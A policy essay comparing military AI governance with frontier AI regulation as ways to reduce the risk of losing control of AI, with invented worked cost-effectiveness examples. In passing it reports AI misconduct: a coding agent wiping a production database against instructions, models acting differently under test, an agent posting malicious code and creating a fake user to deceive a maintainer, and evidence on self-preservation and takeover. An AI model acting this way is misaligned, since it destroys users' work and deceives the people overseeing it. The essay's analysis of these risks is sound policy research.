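# Where to spend policy effort on AI loss of control: military AI or frontier AI development

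## What the two kinds of governance cover

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, standards and company policies that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. One part covers armed forces, and diplomats and defense officials do most of that work. Another part covers the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and legislators, technology regulators and the companies themselves do that work. People worried about losing control of AI can try to reduce the risk through either part.

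Few organizations can work well on both military AI and frontier AI development. A foundation, campaign or policy team with money for one more person-year of work could send someone to Geneva to press diplomats for a treaty on autonomous weapons, or to Sacramento or Brussels to help draft reporting rules for AI developers. The contacts and expertise hardly overlap, so a year spent on one does little for the other. The better choice depends partly on how much danger each effort addresses, but more on how much one extra person can change. Even starting the comparison is difficult, because a defense ministry and an AI company can use the same phrase for quite different things.

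### The terms

*Loss of control* here means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems whose actions matter. For example, an agent (a model that plans and carries out tasks using software tools) might copy itself to rented servers that its developer cannot find and keep working there.

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how severe an incident must be. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, applied the EU wording and the definition in the Safety Report's previous edition to a real incident in which a coding agent wiped a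 company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The incident arguably fits the EU wording, but it falls outside both the Safety Report's definition and the one used here because people regained control easily.

Loss of control can also be passive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts people gradually ceding control as well as AI systems undermining it. The passive version fits military settings rather well. A commander who formally approves every strike, but under time pressure always accepts the machine's recommendation, has given up much of their control even though no system resisted them.

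Stix and colleagues found that defense documents also use "loss of control" to describe an adversary seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, stolen information, and mishaps in air combat. An official who promises to prevent loss of control may therefore mean stopping an adversary from seizing a weapon.

*Misalignment* means that a model pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an example in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent could still navigate, but it ignored the coin and went to the old location because it had learned the wrong goal.

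*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical targeting model that learned from forest scenes and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This is a malfunction, because the model lacks the ability to do the task. Malfunction and misalignment could each set off a loss of control, but the remedies differ. Testing in deserts would expose the targeting model's weakness, but testing is a less certain remedy for misalignment because some models can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each.

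*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the agents built on them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This keeps the definition current as models improve, but makes it less useful to a regulator who has to decide whether a rule applies to a particular company.

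*Military AI* covers any use of AI by armed forces, and much of it has little to do with weapons. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a white paper from a Harvard study group, describes American software from the late 1980s that planned the transport of troops and supplies. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017, used image recognition to identify potential targets in surveillance data. Israel's Lavender system processes satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage for targeting.

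An *autonomous weapon* can, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. It may use little AI. Israel's Harpy, a munition from the late 1980s, loiters in the air and homes in on radar signals using simple tracking functions, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider weapons of that generation predictable. Critics of the similar US definition complain that it could even include naval mines. Other autonomous weapons use more AI. Russia's Lancet drone, now widely used in Ukraine, reportedly has AI-based targeting. A system like Lavender can influence who is killed, but it is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person orders the strike. Rules for autonomous weapons and rules for military AI therefore cover different, partly overlapping sets of systems.

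*Nuclear command and control* is the system of people, sensors, communications and procedures that a state uses to get warning of a nuclear attack and to order and release its own weapons. For example, a satellite detects the heat of a launch, officers judge whether the warning is genuine, and a head of government decides what to do. A state could use AI for detection or advice without giving it any role in the launch order. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the United States' 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop for any nuclear launch did not mention AI systems that advise.

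### The options

An extra person-year could go to any of six kinds of effort. One involves the Political Declaration, a US-led statement from 2023 on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and REAIM, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain held in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. Another involves internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model it has built, often before the public sees it.

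| Option | Who must agree | Does it bind? | Failure it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear human-control pledges | Nuclear-armed states, separately or together | No | A nuclear launch that no human decided on |
| Political Declaration and REAIM | Any state that chooses to endorse | No | Armed forces fielding unreliable systems, or systems nobody answers for |
| UN autonomous-weapons talks | The states party to a conventional-weapons treaty, by consensus | Not so far; legal status of any outcome still open | Weapons that attack people without adequate human judgment |
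| Frontier-developer regulation | A legislature or regulator in one jurisdiction | Yes, where enacted | Developers missing or ignoring dangerous behavior in their models |
| Limits on computing power | Governments with power over chips and data centers; for a worldwide cap, at least the United States and China | Chip export controls do; a cap on training would need new law or a treaty | Developers building more capable models than anyone can yet control |
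| Internal-deployment oversight | The company, or a legislature that compels it | Mostly company policy | A misaligned model doing damage inside the company that built it, for instance by tampering with safety research |

Much of the difference between the two kinds of governance is in the column on who must agree. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of the convention's November 2026 review conference. The states settled for a promise to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak text to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States.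 The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

California needed only its own legislature and governor to enact Senate Bill 53, which lists loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. The state can bind companies within its jurisdiction, including several of the most important ones, but not the Russian or Chinese army. A treaty might bind those armies too, so advocates are often choosing between a rule that is likely to be adopted and an unlikely one that would cover more actors.

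The options also address different causes of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* says that loss of control requires a system with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity. The environment includes how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can access, and what it is allowed to do. Limits on computing power affect capabilities. Regulation of developers mainly affects capabilities and propensity, by making companies test for both. The three military options almost entirely affect the environment, since they concern which decisions a machine may make and who must approve them.

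Oversight of internal deployment also concerns the environment in which an AI system is used, in this case the AI company. Stix and colleagues advise decision-makers to check whether a setting is high-stakes, and give critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development as examples. On that view, a misbehaving system could do unusual harm in either an army or an AI laboratory, and the case for working on one doesn't require dismissing the other.

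Published scenarios give only weak guidance on which setting is more dangerous, too weak to justify shifting a budget. The same team reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 had enough detail for a rough estimate of economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction and one in large-scale war. But the team sorted the scenarios by outcome rather than by where the AI was working when things went wrong, and it warned that extinction may be overrepresented because its cost is easier to calculate.

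### Separate institutions

Military AI governance grew out of arms control and defense administration. In 2013, members of the conventional-weapons convention set up a group to study autonomous weapons. In 2016 they gave it a mandate to recommend rules, and in 2019 they endorsed guiding principles. Foreign ministries send the delegations, while defense ministries write the domestic rules. The Pentagon has a directive on autonomy in weapons (3000.09) and adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. NATO adopted six in 2021. The Belfer Center paper finds no global agreement that regulates military AI, only overlapping, non-binding frameworks.

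Civilian AI governance comes from other sources. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on voluntary guidelines for developers of advanced AI through the Hiroshima AI Process. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, collects the companies' reports on how they comply. The EU has the AI Act, which exempts systems intended exclusively for military use. Developers also have their own safety policies.

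People who work on civilian AI governance are often open about its separation from military AI governance. The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Its contributors came from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and from universities including Cambridge and Tsinghua. The report calls military applications an important part of AI safety governance but excludes them as beyond its research focus.

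On the military side, Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe AI researchers as largely isolated from governance discussions. They write that defense officials led the early efforts with little technical input, and that researchers often do not know their work may end up in weapons. They are arguing for a bigger role for researchers, which is a reason to discount their account somewhat. But they also report that militaries worldwide worry about lacking the AI expertise to update their own doctrine and rules, which supports that account.

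Experience in one kind of governance therefore helps little with the other. A veteran of the Geneva talks knows how delegations negotiate the wording of a consensus text but may never have read a developer's safety tests, and a specialist in those tests may not know which office in a defense ministry approves a weapon. Either could learn the other field, but the time spent learning would use up part of the person-year.

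### Shared models

Separate institutions govern military AI and frontier AI development, but the two increasingly share the same technology. Google, Meta and OpenAI at first barred military use of their models and later dropped the restriction. In July 2025 the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it apply AI to national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). That December it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models.

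At the start of the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a higher figure from the same week. The platform offers Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok.

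User counts are weak evidence of what the models do, and a lot of this use is office work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports one official's claim that 20 minutes with Claude at home matched four hours on government systems. But commercial frontier models also run in classified systems, including the Maven Smart System, the successor to Project Maven. ChatGPT and Grok have replaced Claude there since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. The department plans to deploy frontier models across its secret and top-secret networks. The Belfer Center paper describes military use in China as well, where researchers at Xi'an Technological University used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations.

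The armed forces also influence developers. OpenAI built a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's platform (OpenAI, *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). Documents that the news outlet The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show that the US military wanted a tool from the company with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). Developers adjust how readily a model refuses requests as a safety measure, so a large customer that wants fewer refusals is bargaining over settings that a civilian regulator might also care about.

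If a frontier model has learned a bad goal in training, a military version may well inherit it, and the officers who use it are unlikely to find out. A rule that requires the developer to look for such faults could therefore protect the military even if the rule doesn't mention it. The protection weakens once the military customizes the model or changes its permissions on a network that civilian inspectors can't access.

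## How to compare the value of extra policy effort

A funder needs a common unit to compare a year of policy work in Geneva with a year in Sacramento. The usual method comes from philanthropy. Karnofsky (2014), in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, looked for areas of US policy that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, might fund. A related Open Philanthropy post names importance, tractability and crowdedness as criteria. Open Philanthropy applied them to broad causes, so that a grant could pay for research into the best policy, for advocacy, or for work on the details of a change already under way. The grantmaker is now called Coefficient Giving, and its *Strategic cause selection* describes the criteria as "proximate metrics" for cost-effectiveness, meaning that they stand in for how much good another dollar or person will do.

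*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, turns the criteria into quantities that multiply together. Scale is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that people could expect to solve by doubling the effort on it. Neglectedness is how little effort the problem gets now, which determines how much one more person adds. One more person increases the effort by 10% if ten people already work on the problem, but by only 0.1% if a thousand do.

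The scores depend on how people define the problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones, as malaria does against global health, because someone has already picked out the promising part. A well-chosen nuclear pledge could outscore "AI regulation" for the same reason. It is fairer to compare the best military and frontier AI projects that the money could fund.

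A small field is not always a good place to spend money. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written for donors, says that the largest organizations working on autonomous weapons concentrate on humanitarian issues and leave strategic risks, such as accidental escalation, relatively neglected. But it also argues that a treaty ban, the most popular proposal, is not the most tractable, and instead recommends confidence-building measures among the main military powers. These are voluntary steps, such as a hotline, that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their forces.

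### A worked example

Someone choosing between policies can make the criteria more specific by following a rule from proposal to effect. The value of the extra effort is then:

*share of total loss-of-control risk that passes through the channel × increase in the chance of adoption × chance of compliance × fraction of the channel's risk removed if the parties keep the rule*

A channel is a setting in which people could lose control of AI, here armed forces or frontier developers. The share measures scale. The other three inputs together measure tractability, meaning what an added unit of effort achieves. Neglectedness has no separate input because it affects the adoption figure. The hundredth lobbyist on a bill, for example, usually changes its chances of passing less than the first did.

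Suppose a funder can pay for one more small policy team for a year, and the team would cost the same whether it worked on military AI or frontier AI development. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Input (invented numbers) | Military rule | Frontier rule | Frontier rule, adoption figure halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total risk | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Increase in chance of adoption | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
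| Chance of compliance | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Fraction of the channel's risk removed | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Product | 0.0002 | 0.00025 | 0.00013 |

The military team raises the chance that its pledge is adopted by two percentage points, perhaps because the pledge is modest and several governments already partly support it. The frontier team raises the chance that its bill is adopted by only a fifth of a point, because companies and many other groups are already lobbying on it. But the frontier rule covers more of the total risk and removes a larger share of the risk it covers. The frontier team's expected effect is therefore slightly larger, removing about one part in 4,000 of the total risk, compared with one part in 5,000 for the military team.

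The frontier option loses its lead to the military rule if the frontier team raises the chance of adoption by 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.2. The two options are equal at about 0.16 points, and nobody can estimate a political effect that precisely.

The adoption figure is probably the most uncertain input. Estimating it means comparing what happened to a bill with what would have happened without one team's work, and there are too few similar bills to learn from. 80,000 Hours considers tractability the hardest criterion to score because it means predicting the future. The share of risk is nearly as uncertain because the published scenarios include little detail about where things go wrong. Compliance is somewhat easier to judge because arms agreements and company rules have a history, though some rules are much easier to check than others. Experts can at least debate the fraction of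 risk removed by reading the rule and considering which failures it would prevent.

Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the eight inputs is typically off by a factor of three, and the errors are independent, the ratio between the two products is typically off by a factor of about 20. That error is much larger than the estimated ratio of 1.25. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when one problem scores about 100 times better than another, and it considers a factor of 30 a close call.

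The calculation is still useful because it shows what someone must believe to prefer one rule over the other. With these numbers, someone who prefers the frontier rule must believe that a team working on it changes its chance of adoption at least a twelfth as much as a team working on the military rule changes that rule's chance. People can argue about this ratio more productively than about which problem is more important.

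### Dividing a larger budget

Each new team leaves less for the next one to do, so a funder with money for 20 new teams shouldn't send them all to whichever side ranked higher. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explains why this decline might follow a regular pattern in fields with many separate problems, such as lobbying for a range of related policy changes. Suppose some changes take a few days of work and others take decades, and people start with the easiest. Each doubling of total effort then brings roughly the same benefit. Going from 10 teams to 20 achieves about as much as going from 20 to 40, so the value of one more team is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the number of existing teams.

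Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each side now has 40 teams and that the table gives the value of adding one more. The funder should send the first ten new teams to frontier work. That brings frontier work to 50 teams and lowers the value of another from 0.00025 to 0.0002, the same as on the military side. The funder should then keep the two values equal by sending about six of the remaining ten teams to frontier work and four to military work. If the values differed at the end, moving a team to the side with the higher value would do more good.

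A donor who can pay for only one team should choose either military AI or frontier AI development, since one team barely changes the value of extra work in either area. 80,000 Hours similarly says that a person can focus on one or two problems, while a large community should spread out. The person then has to judge which area should get a larger share of the community's effort than it does now.

Cotton-Barratt notes that the pattern may not hold at the beginning or end of a field, or where one success would be worth far more than all the others, as a worldwide limit on training compute might be. He still expects roughly the same diminishing returns, on average, when nobody knows how hard a problem is. But we know one reason an autonomous-weapons treaty is hard, which is that Russia can block consensus in Geneva. Another team probably adds little there unless it has some influence in Moscow.

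### Upstream and downstream control

The case for frontier regulation looks stronger once a funder counts the armed forces that buy frontier models. Controls on development apply before a model reaches any customer, so they also protect military users. Where armed forces depend on commercial research, a rule that slows commercial development also slows military development. Part of the risk from military AI would then also count as risk that frontier regulation can reduce.

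This can make only a limited difference in the worked example. If frontier rules protected against every danger in the military channel as well as they do in their own, the frontier share would rise from 0.70 to 0.90 and the product from 0.00025 to 0.00032. The frontier rule would have a larger lead, but halving its adoption figure would still put it behind.

The actual gain would be smaller, because many military systems contain no frontier model and armed forces can alter the models they buy. A government can also regulate AI companies strictly while paying for separate military models. The argument for working upstream, on frontier development, is strongest for general-purpose agents on American military networks and very weak for Russian or Chinese weapons.

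One argument for working downstream, at the point of use, is that military errors can be irreversible. Nobody can recall a launched nuclear missile the way a company can withdraw a faulty chatbot. Founders Pledge calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier", and its concerns include faster decisions, automation bias (people's tendency to defer to a machine), and accidents and escalation caused by complex systems. Another argument is that upstream rules may not apply to military AI. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts purely military systems, so downstream controls may be the only ones available.

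The risk of irreversible errors is a good reason to care about nuclear systems, but a weaker one to care about military AI in general, much of which is office software and logistics. Irreversible errors can also happen outside armed forces. Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI models on human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, is worried about AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military. That would be at least as hard to reverse as a missile launch, and it could begin in a company's data center.

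Some of the harm that Founders Pledge describes also falls outside loss of control. If two governments knowingly go to war because they expected autonomous weapons to keep their losses low, people are still in control. A donor who values preventing war for its own sake should count that benefit separately. It could easily outweigh the small differences in the worked example.

Exempting armed forces from frontier AI rules increases the share of risk that only military AI rules can address, but it does not make those rules more likely to be adopted. Legislators grant the exemptions partly because of secrecy and the fear of falling behind a rival, and the same concerns make governments reluctant to accept limits on their military use of AI.

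### Moving people and money

The calculation so far is based on a policy team being equally good at either job. 80,000 Hours adds a score for personal fit, which includes skills and connections, and says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. That difference is far larger than the 25% gap between 0.0002 and 0.00025. Someone who knows the officials reviewing new weapons should probably stay in military policy, even if they think frontier regulation is slightly better in general.

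Security clearances are another barrier. Officials can discuss classified uses of AI only with people who hold one. In the United States, a government agency or contractor has to sponsor an advocate's application, and foreigners are generally ineligible. Work on state legislation doesn't require a clearance. Moving from military to frontier policy is therefore probably easier than moving the other way.

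Funding is easier to shift between the two areas than staff, but only if there are people to hire. Founders Pledge reports that work on the strategic risks of military AI is short of talent and has room for more funding. 80,000 Hours points out that people underestimate how well they could learn a new subject, so a funder shouldn't assume that only today's specialists could do the work.

### How large the total risk is

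The worked example gives fractions of the total risk of losing control, and experts disagree widely about its size. In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues) reviewed the experimental evidence and judged loss of control "weakly plausible".

They selected 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three of them independently judged whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results would carry over to real use. They settled differences by majority vote. A study that failed any of these tests counted only as "speculative" evidence. A study marked mostly "proceed with caution" made the property "weakly plausible", or "weakly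 implausible" if it had found evidence against the property.

Six of the eight properties came out as weakly plausible. Two studies of self-copying contradicted each other. The evidence was weakly against models having situational awareness, which is knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. No study got the top mark for how well its results apply to real use. For example, in one self-preservation experiment on 16 models, the models could pursue their goal only by doing harm, so they may just have been solving the problem as posed.

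Uuk and colleagues use "weakly plausible" to grade the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. They point out that realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities may be too risky to run, so the evidence could stay weak even if the danger were great. The review covers only models available up to mid-2025, and its finding on situational awareness already looks dated, since some models can now tell a test from real use.

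Christiano is far more alarmed. In November 2026 he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells reports that Christiano found it hard to say what "high" means, but put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later he said on a podcast that the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

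He has changed his mind about this. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. His reasons include the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems produced in about a month. Another, reported in Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), comes from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. A Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, then created a fake user to persuade the code's maintainer that it was reasonable. This is closer to real use than most of the experiments in the review, because the agent was trying to deceive a real person. But one case is little evidence of how often this happens.

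Other well-informed people are less pessimistic. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. These forecasts are about AI's abilities, and more would have to go wrong for a takeover to happen. Someone who shares Erdil's view would find it hard to accept a 50% chance of takeover by late 2029.

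The total risk of losing control of AI scales the value of both options equally, so it can't change their ranking by itself. If the total is 50%, the invented military rule lowers the chance of losing control by 1 in 10,000 and the frontier rule lowers it by 1.25 in 10,000. If the total is 1%, the reductions are 2 in a million and 2.5 in a million. A funder therefore needs an estimate of the total risk to choose between AI and malaria, but mostly doesn't need one to choose between military and frontier AI policy.

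Evidence can change the ranking if it affects one channel more than the other. Uuk and colleagues left out passive loss of control, such as a commander who always accepts the machine's recommendation. Suppose their review leads a funder to lower their estimate of the risk of active loss of control to a quarter of its earlier level, and that all the frontier risk in the worked example is active but only half the military risk is. The frontier product then falls to about 0.00006 and the military product to about 0.00012, so the military rule is worth about twice as much. Someone persuaded by Paul Christiano would instead give more weight to frontier development. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarizes his view that people might be unable to control even a system trained entirely inside a data center, which puts most of the danger with developers.

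Timing can also change the ranking, because a rule that takes effect in 2030 removes none of the risk that comes before it. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued for giving extra weight to dangers that might come early, since fewer people will have had time to work on them. Using the median guesses of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he calculated that work on AI arriving soon was about three times as valuable as work on AI arriving later. When he assumed instead that work done now attracts more people in future, work on the later scenarios was about one and a half times as valuable as work on the early ones. Replacing one colleague's guesses with another's could also reverse which was more valuable.

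If Christiano is right about the next three years, a UN treaty would probably come too late to prevent much of the risk, since the talks are due to run until 2028. Many laws on frontier AI would also come too late, so steps that a few people can take quickly would have an advantage. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months. According to Constantin, Christiano thinks this pause would be reasonably likely to happen if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it, but he admits that few people share his position.

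## How funders and organisations divide their effort

Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs give money away, supports work on both military AI and frontier AI. Its Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR) Fund pools donations and spends them on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) lists ten grants that year worth $1,676,315, of the $3,573,260 granted since the fund began. The fund doesn't separate military AI from frontier AI, but its grants fall roughly into four groups.

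| Main subject | Grants in 2025 (rounded) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Research on ending a nuclear war once it has started ($400,000); a US–China–Russia dialogue ($250,000); talks among nuclear experts from rival states ($40,000) | $690,000 |
| Advanced AI | A dialogue between the US, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan ($250,000); planning for US–China talks ($140,000); journalism ($100,000); briefings for US officials ($50,000) | $540,000 |
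| AI and biosecurity | A US–China dialogue that also covers advanced AI ($200,000); expertise for the US government ($150,000) | $350,000 |
| Arms-control training | Teaching negotiators about advanced AI ($100,000) | $100,000 |

None of the ten grants is mainly about autonomous weapons. Military AI is at most a secondary topic, as in the $400,000 project, which also covers nuclear command and control. This is a little surprising, because the organization told donors in 2022 that military AI was underfunded. The split could change quickly, though, because the fund has spent only a small part of its money. It took in about $8.3 million in 2025 and still held $7.5 million in early December.

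The fund is also a small part of the giving that Founders Pledge influences, since its members give directly too. By Founders Pledge's count, its community gave $30.3 million to charities working on global risks in 2023, including $9.2 million to charities it recommends.

Other funders draw the boundaries differently. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* puts confidence-building measures for military AI in the same portfolio as nuclear risk, and frontier AI in another. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, filed a grant for similar work under potential risks from advanced AI. The grant, described in *Center for a New American Security*, gave that Washington think tank $101,187 over 18 months for experts from the US, Russia, China and Europe to study confidence-building measures for military AI. Someone adding up grants by category would therefore count the same kind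 of work as nuclear security at one funder and AI safety at the other.

Joint grants can also be counted twice. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, set up the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers in 2025 with Founders Pledge and two other funders. In its first round, the consortium received nearly 500 applications and gave $5.44 million to 12 projects. The $40,000 for nuclear experts in the table came through this consortium, so adding the consortium's total to the fund's would count some money twice. The $5.44 million also can't be used to work out how much Longview itself contributed or what it spends on AI.

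The Future of Life Institute (FLI) campaigns on both autonomous weapons and more powerful AI, so its overall budget would be a poor guide to how much it spends on each. Spending by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, would count entirely as military AI, but much of the concern behind such campaigns is humanitarian and has little to do with loss of control. Nobody can use these figures to calculate a total for each field or the ratio between them.

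A narrower and more useful estimate comes from Founders Pledge, which puts all philanthropic funding for unofficial diplomacy involving the US at $1 million to $4 million a year. It says one session of these talks usually costs $100,000 to $300,000. A single extra session at $200,000 would increase the field's budget by 5% to 20%, which makes the field very neglected by the standard of the previous section. Founders Pledge is asking for donations to pay for more of these talks, so it has a reason to stress the shortage, but as one of their largest funders it's also well placed to know about it.

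### The dispute over autonomous weapons

The small share for autonomous weapons largely reflects doubts among people who worry about AI risk. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, tried to answer these doubts in November 2020 on a forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways to do good. He had the impression that parts of the movement were skeptical but had never seen anyone set out the argument in detail. Kyle Bogosian had done so in two earlier posts, from August 2017 and November 2019, both listed on the EA Forum's *Autonomous weapon* page. Bogosian replied to Aguirre in the comments.

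Aguirre's most relevant argument for loss of control was that governing autonomous weapons is practice for governing more powerful AI. Governments will eventually have to agree on which decisions machines may make, while keeping secrets and fearing that a rival will get ahead. The institutions for this will probably take years to build. Civilian bodies such as the OECD can't easily fill this role because they exclude military questions to make agreement easier. Autonomous weapons looked like a good place to start because the public disliked them and few companies profited from them.

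The Future of Life Institute also based a podcast interview on the idea that governing these weapons might be a critical first step toward global cooperation on AI. When it launched its fund, Founders Pledge suggested that confidence-building measures for military AI could also give long-term AI governance a "focal point".

Aguirre expected autonomous weapons to offer military powers an easy first success, but so far they haven't. Six years later, the Geneva talks have led only to an agreement to keep talking, and several frontier AI companies sell to the Pentagon. Two of Bogosian's points have held up well. Bogosian argued in 2017 that arms control seems to work only when the weapons aren't vital to national security, and added in the 2020 exchange that autonomous weapons would get harder to restrict as they became more useful in battle.

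A failed negotiation can still be good practice if the people involved use its lessons elsewhere, but few of the diplomats in Geneva work on frontier AI.

Another commenter thought there was at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AI would come from scientific or commercial work, where a treaty about warfare would help little. Aguirre accepted much of this objection. He said that if such AI developed firmly in the private sector, with governments playing a secondary role, work on autonomous weapons would set less of a precedent and work at bodies like the OECD would matter more. Private companies have since built the leading models, so by Aguirre's reasoning the practice argument is weaker than it looked in 2020. It would become stronger again if governments took over frontier development.

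Commenters also doubted that anyone could draw a workable line between autonomous and non-autonomous weapons. One pointed out that requiring a human in the loop achieves little if that person presses "confirm" every time without understanding the decision. Another noted that university researchers and delivery companies develop much the same navigation software as arms makers, so banning the weapons would leave most of the technology in place.

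Aguirre replied that a hard problem may still be worth attempting, and suggested that governments could ban weapons designed to kill people but allow automated systems that shoot down missiles. Simmons-Edler and colleagues instead narrow the category to autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. Either definition might work in a treaty. But Aguirre's explicitly excludes software that identifies targets for a human to approve, which is the kind the commenter's bored official would be using. The commenter is therefore right about passive loss of control, even if too pessimistic about whether diplomats can define a weapon.

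### Escalation and cheap drones

Aguirre's other arguments were about war. An army wants its weapons to be predictable to its own officers and unpredictable to the enemy, and it's hard to have both. When autonomous weapons fight each other, the side that reacts faster has an advantage. Aguirre feared that this would lead to unforeseeable clashes that moved too fast for anyone to stop, which would be a loss of control even if every weapon worked as designed.

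A simple calculation shows why a small risk of this kind could matter so much. Suppose that *N* soldiers would die in a war fought by people, and that a nuclear exchange would kill *M* people. If autonomous weapons save all the soldiers but raise the chance of a nuclear exchange by *d*, they cost more lives than they save whenever

*d* × *M* > *N*

With 50,000 soldiers and a billion nuclear deaths, *d* only has to exceed 1 in 20,000.

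Bogosian thought that autonomous weapons might make escalation less likely. A government can accept money for a destroyed machine more easily than for dead soldiers, and an incident without deaths puts less pressure on leaders to retaliate. About 87,000 people a year were dying in conflicts involving states, and Bogosian estimated that if automation cut this by a quarter, it would save around 650,000 lives over three decades.

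These savings are large, but a small increase in the chance of nuclear war would cancel them out. In the same exchange, Bogosian used middle values from Aguirre's ranges: a 10% chance of nuclear war over the next few decades and 4 billion deaths if it happens. On those figures, if autonomous weapons raised the chance of nuclear war from 10% to about 10.02%, that would offset the 650,000 lives saved. Bogosian conceded that escalation to nuclear war mattered much more than the direct effects. The disagreement is then about whether autonomy makes escalation more or less likely, and neither of them had data on that. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list unanticipated escalation among the risks of AI-powered weapons, but they argue for this risk without measuring it.

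Aguirre also warned that small drones could become weapons of mass destruction, because one person could use them to kill a great many others. A drone might cost $100, so if half missed and delivery doubled the cost, each death would cost $400. Bogosian answered that nobody seemed to be developing such drones publicly, three years after FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a film about them. Bogosian also argued that short range and simple defenses would limit an attack on a city. The war in Ukraine has made the first point look wrong, but the second is still untested, since soldiers at the front are a different target from civilians in buildings.

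Bogosian's remaining worry was that campaigns against these weapons might weaken the armed forces of Western democracies, where activists had most influence, without restraining Russia or China. The main example was Google, which left Project Maven after its employees protested. Google later returned to Pentagon work, which suggests that both the protesters' success and any harm to the armed forces were temporary.

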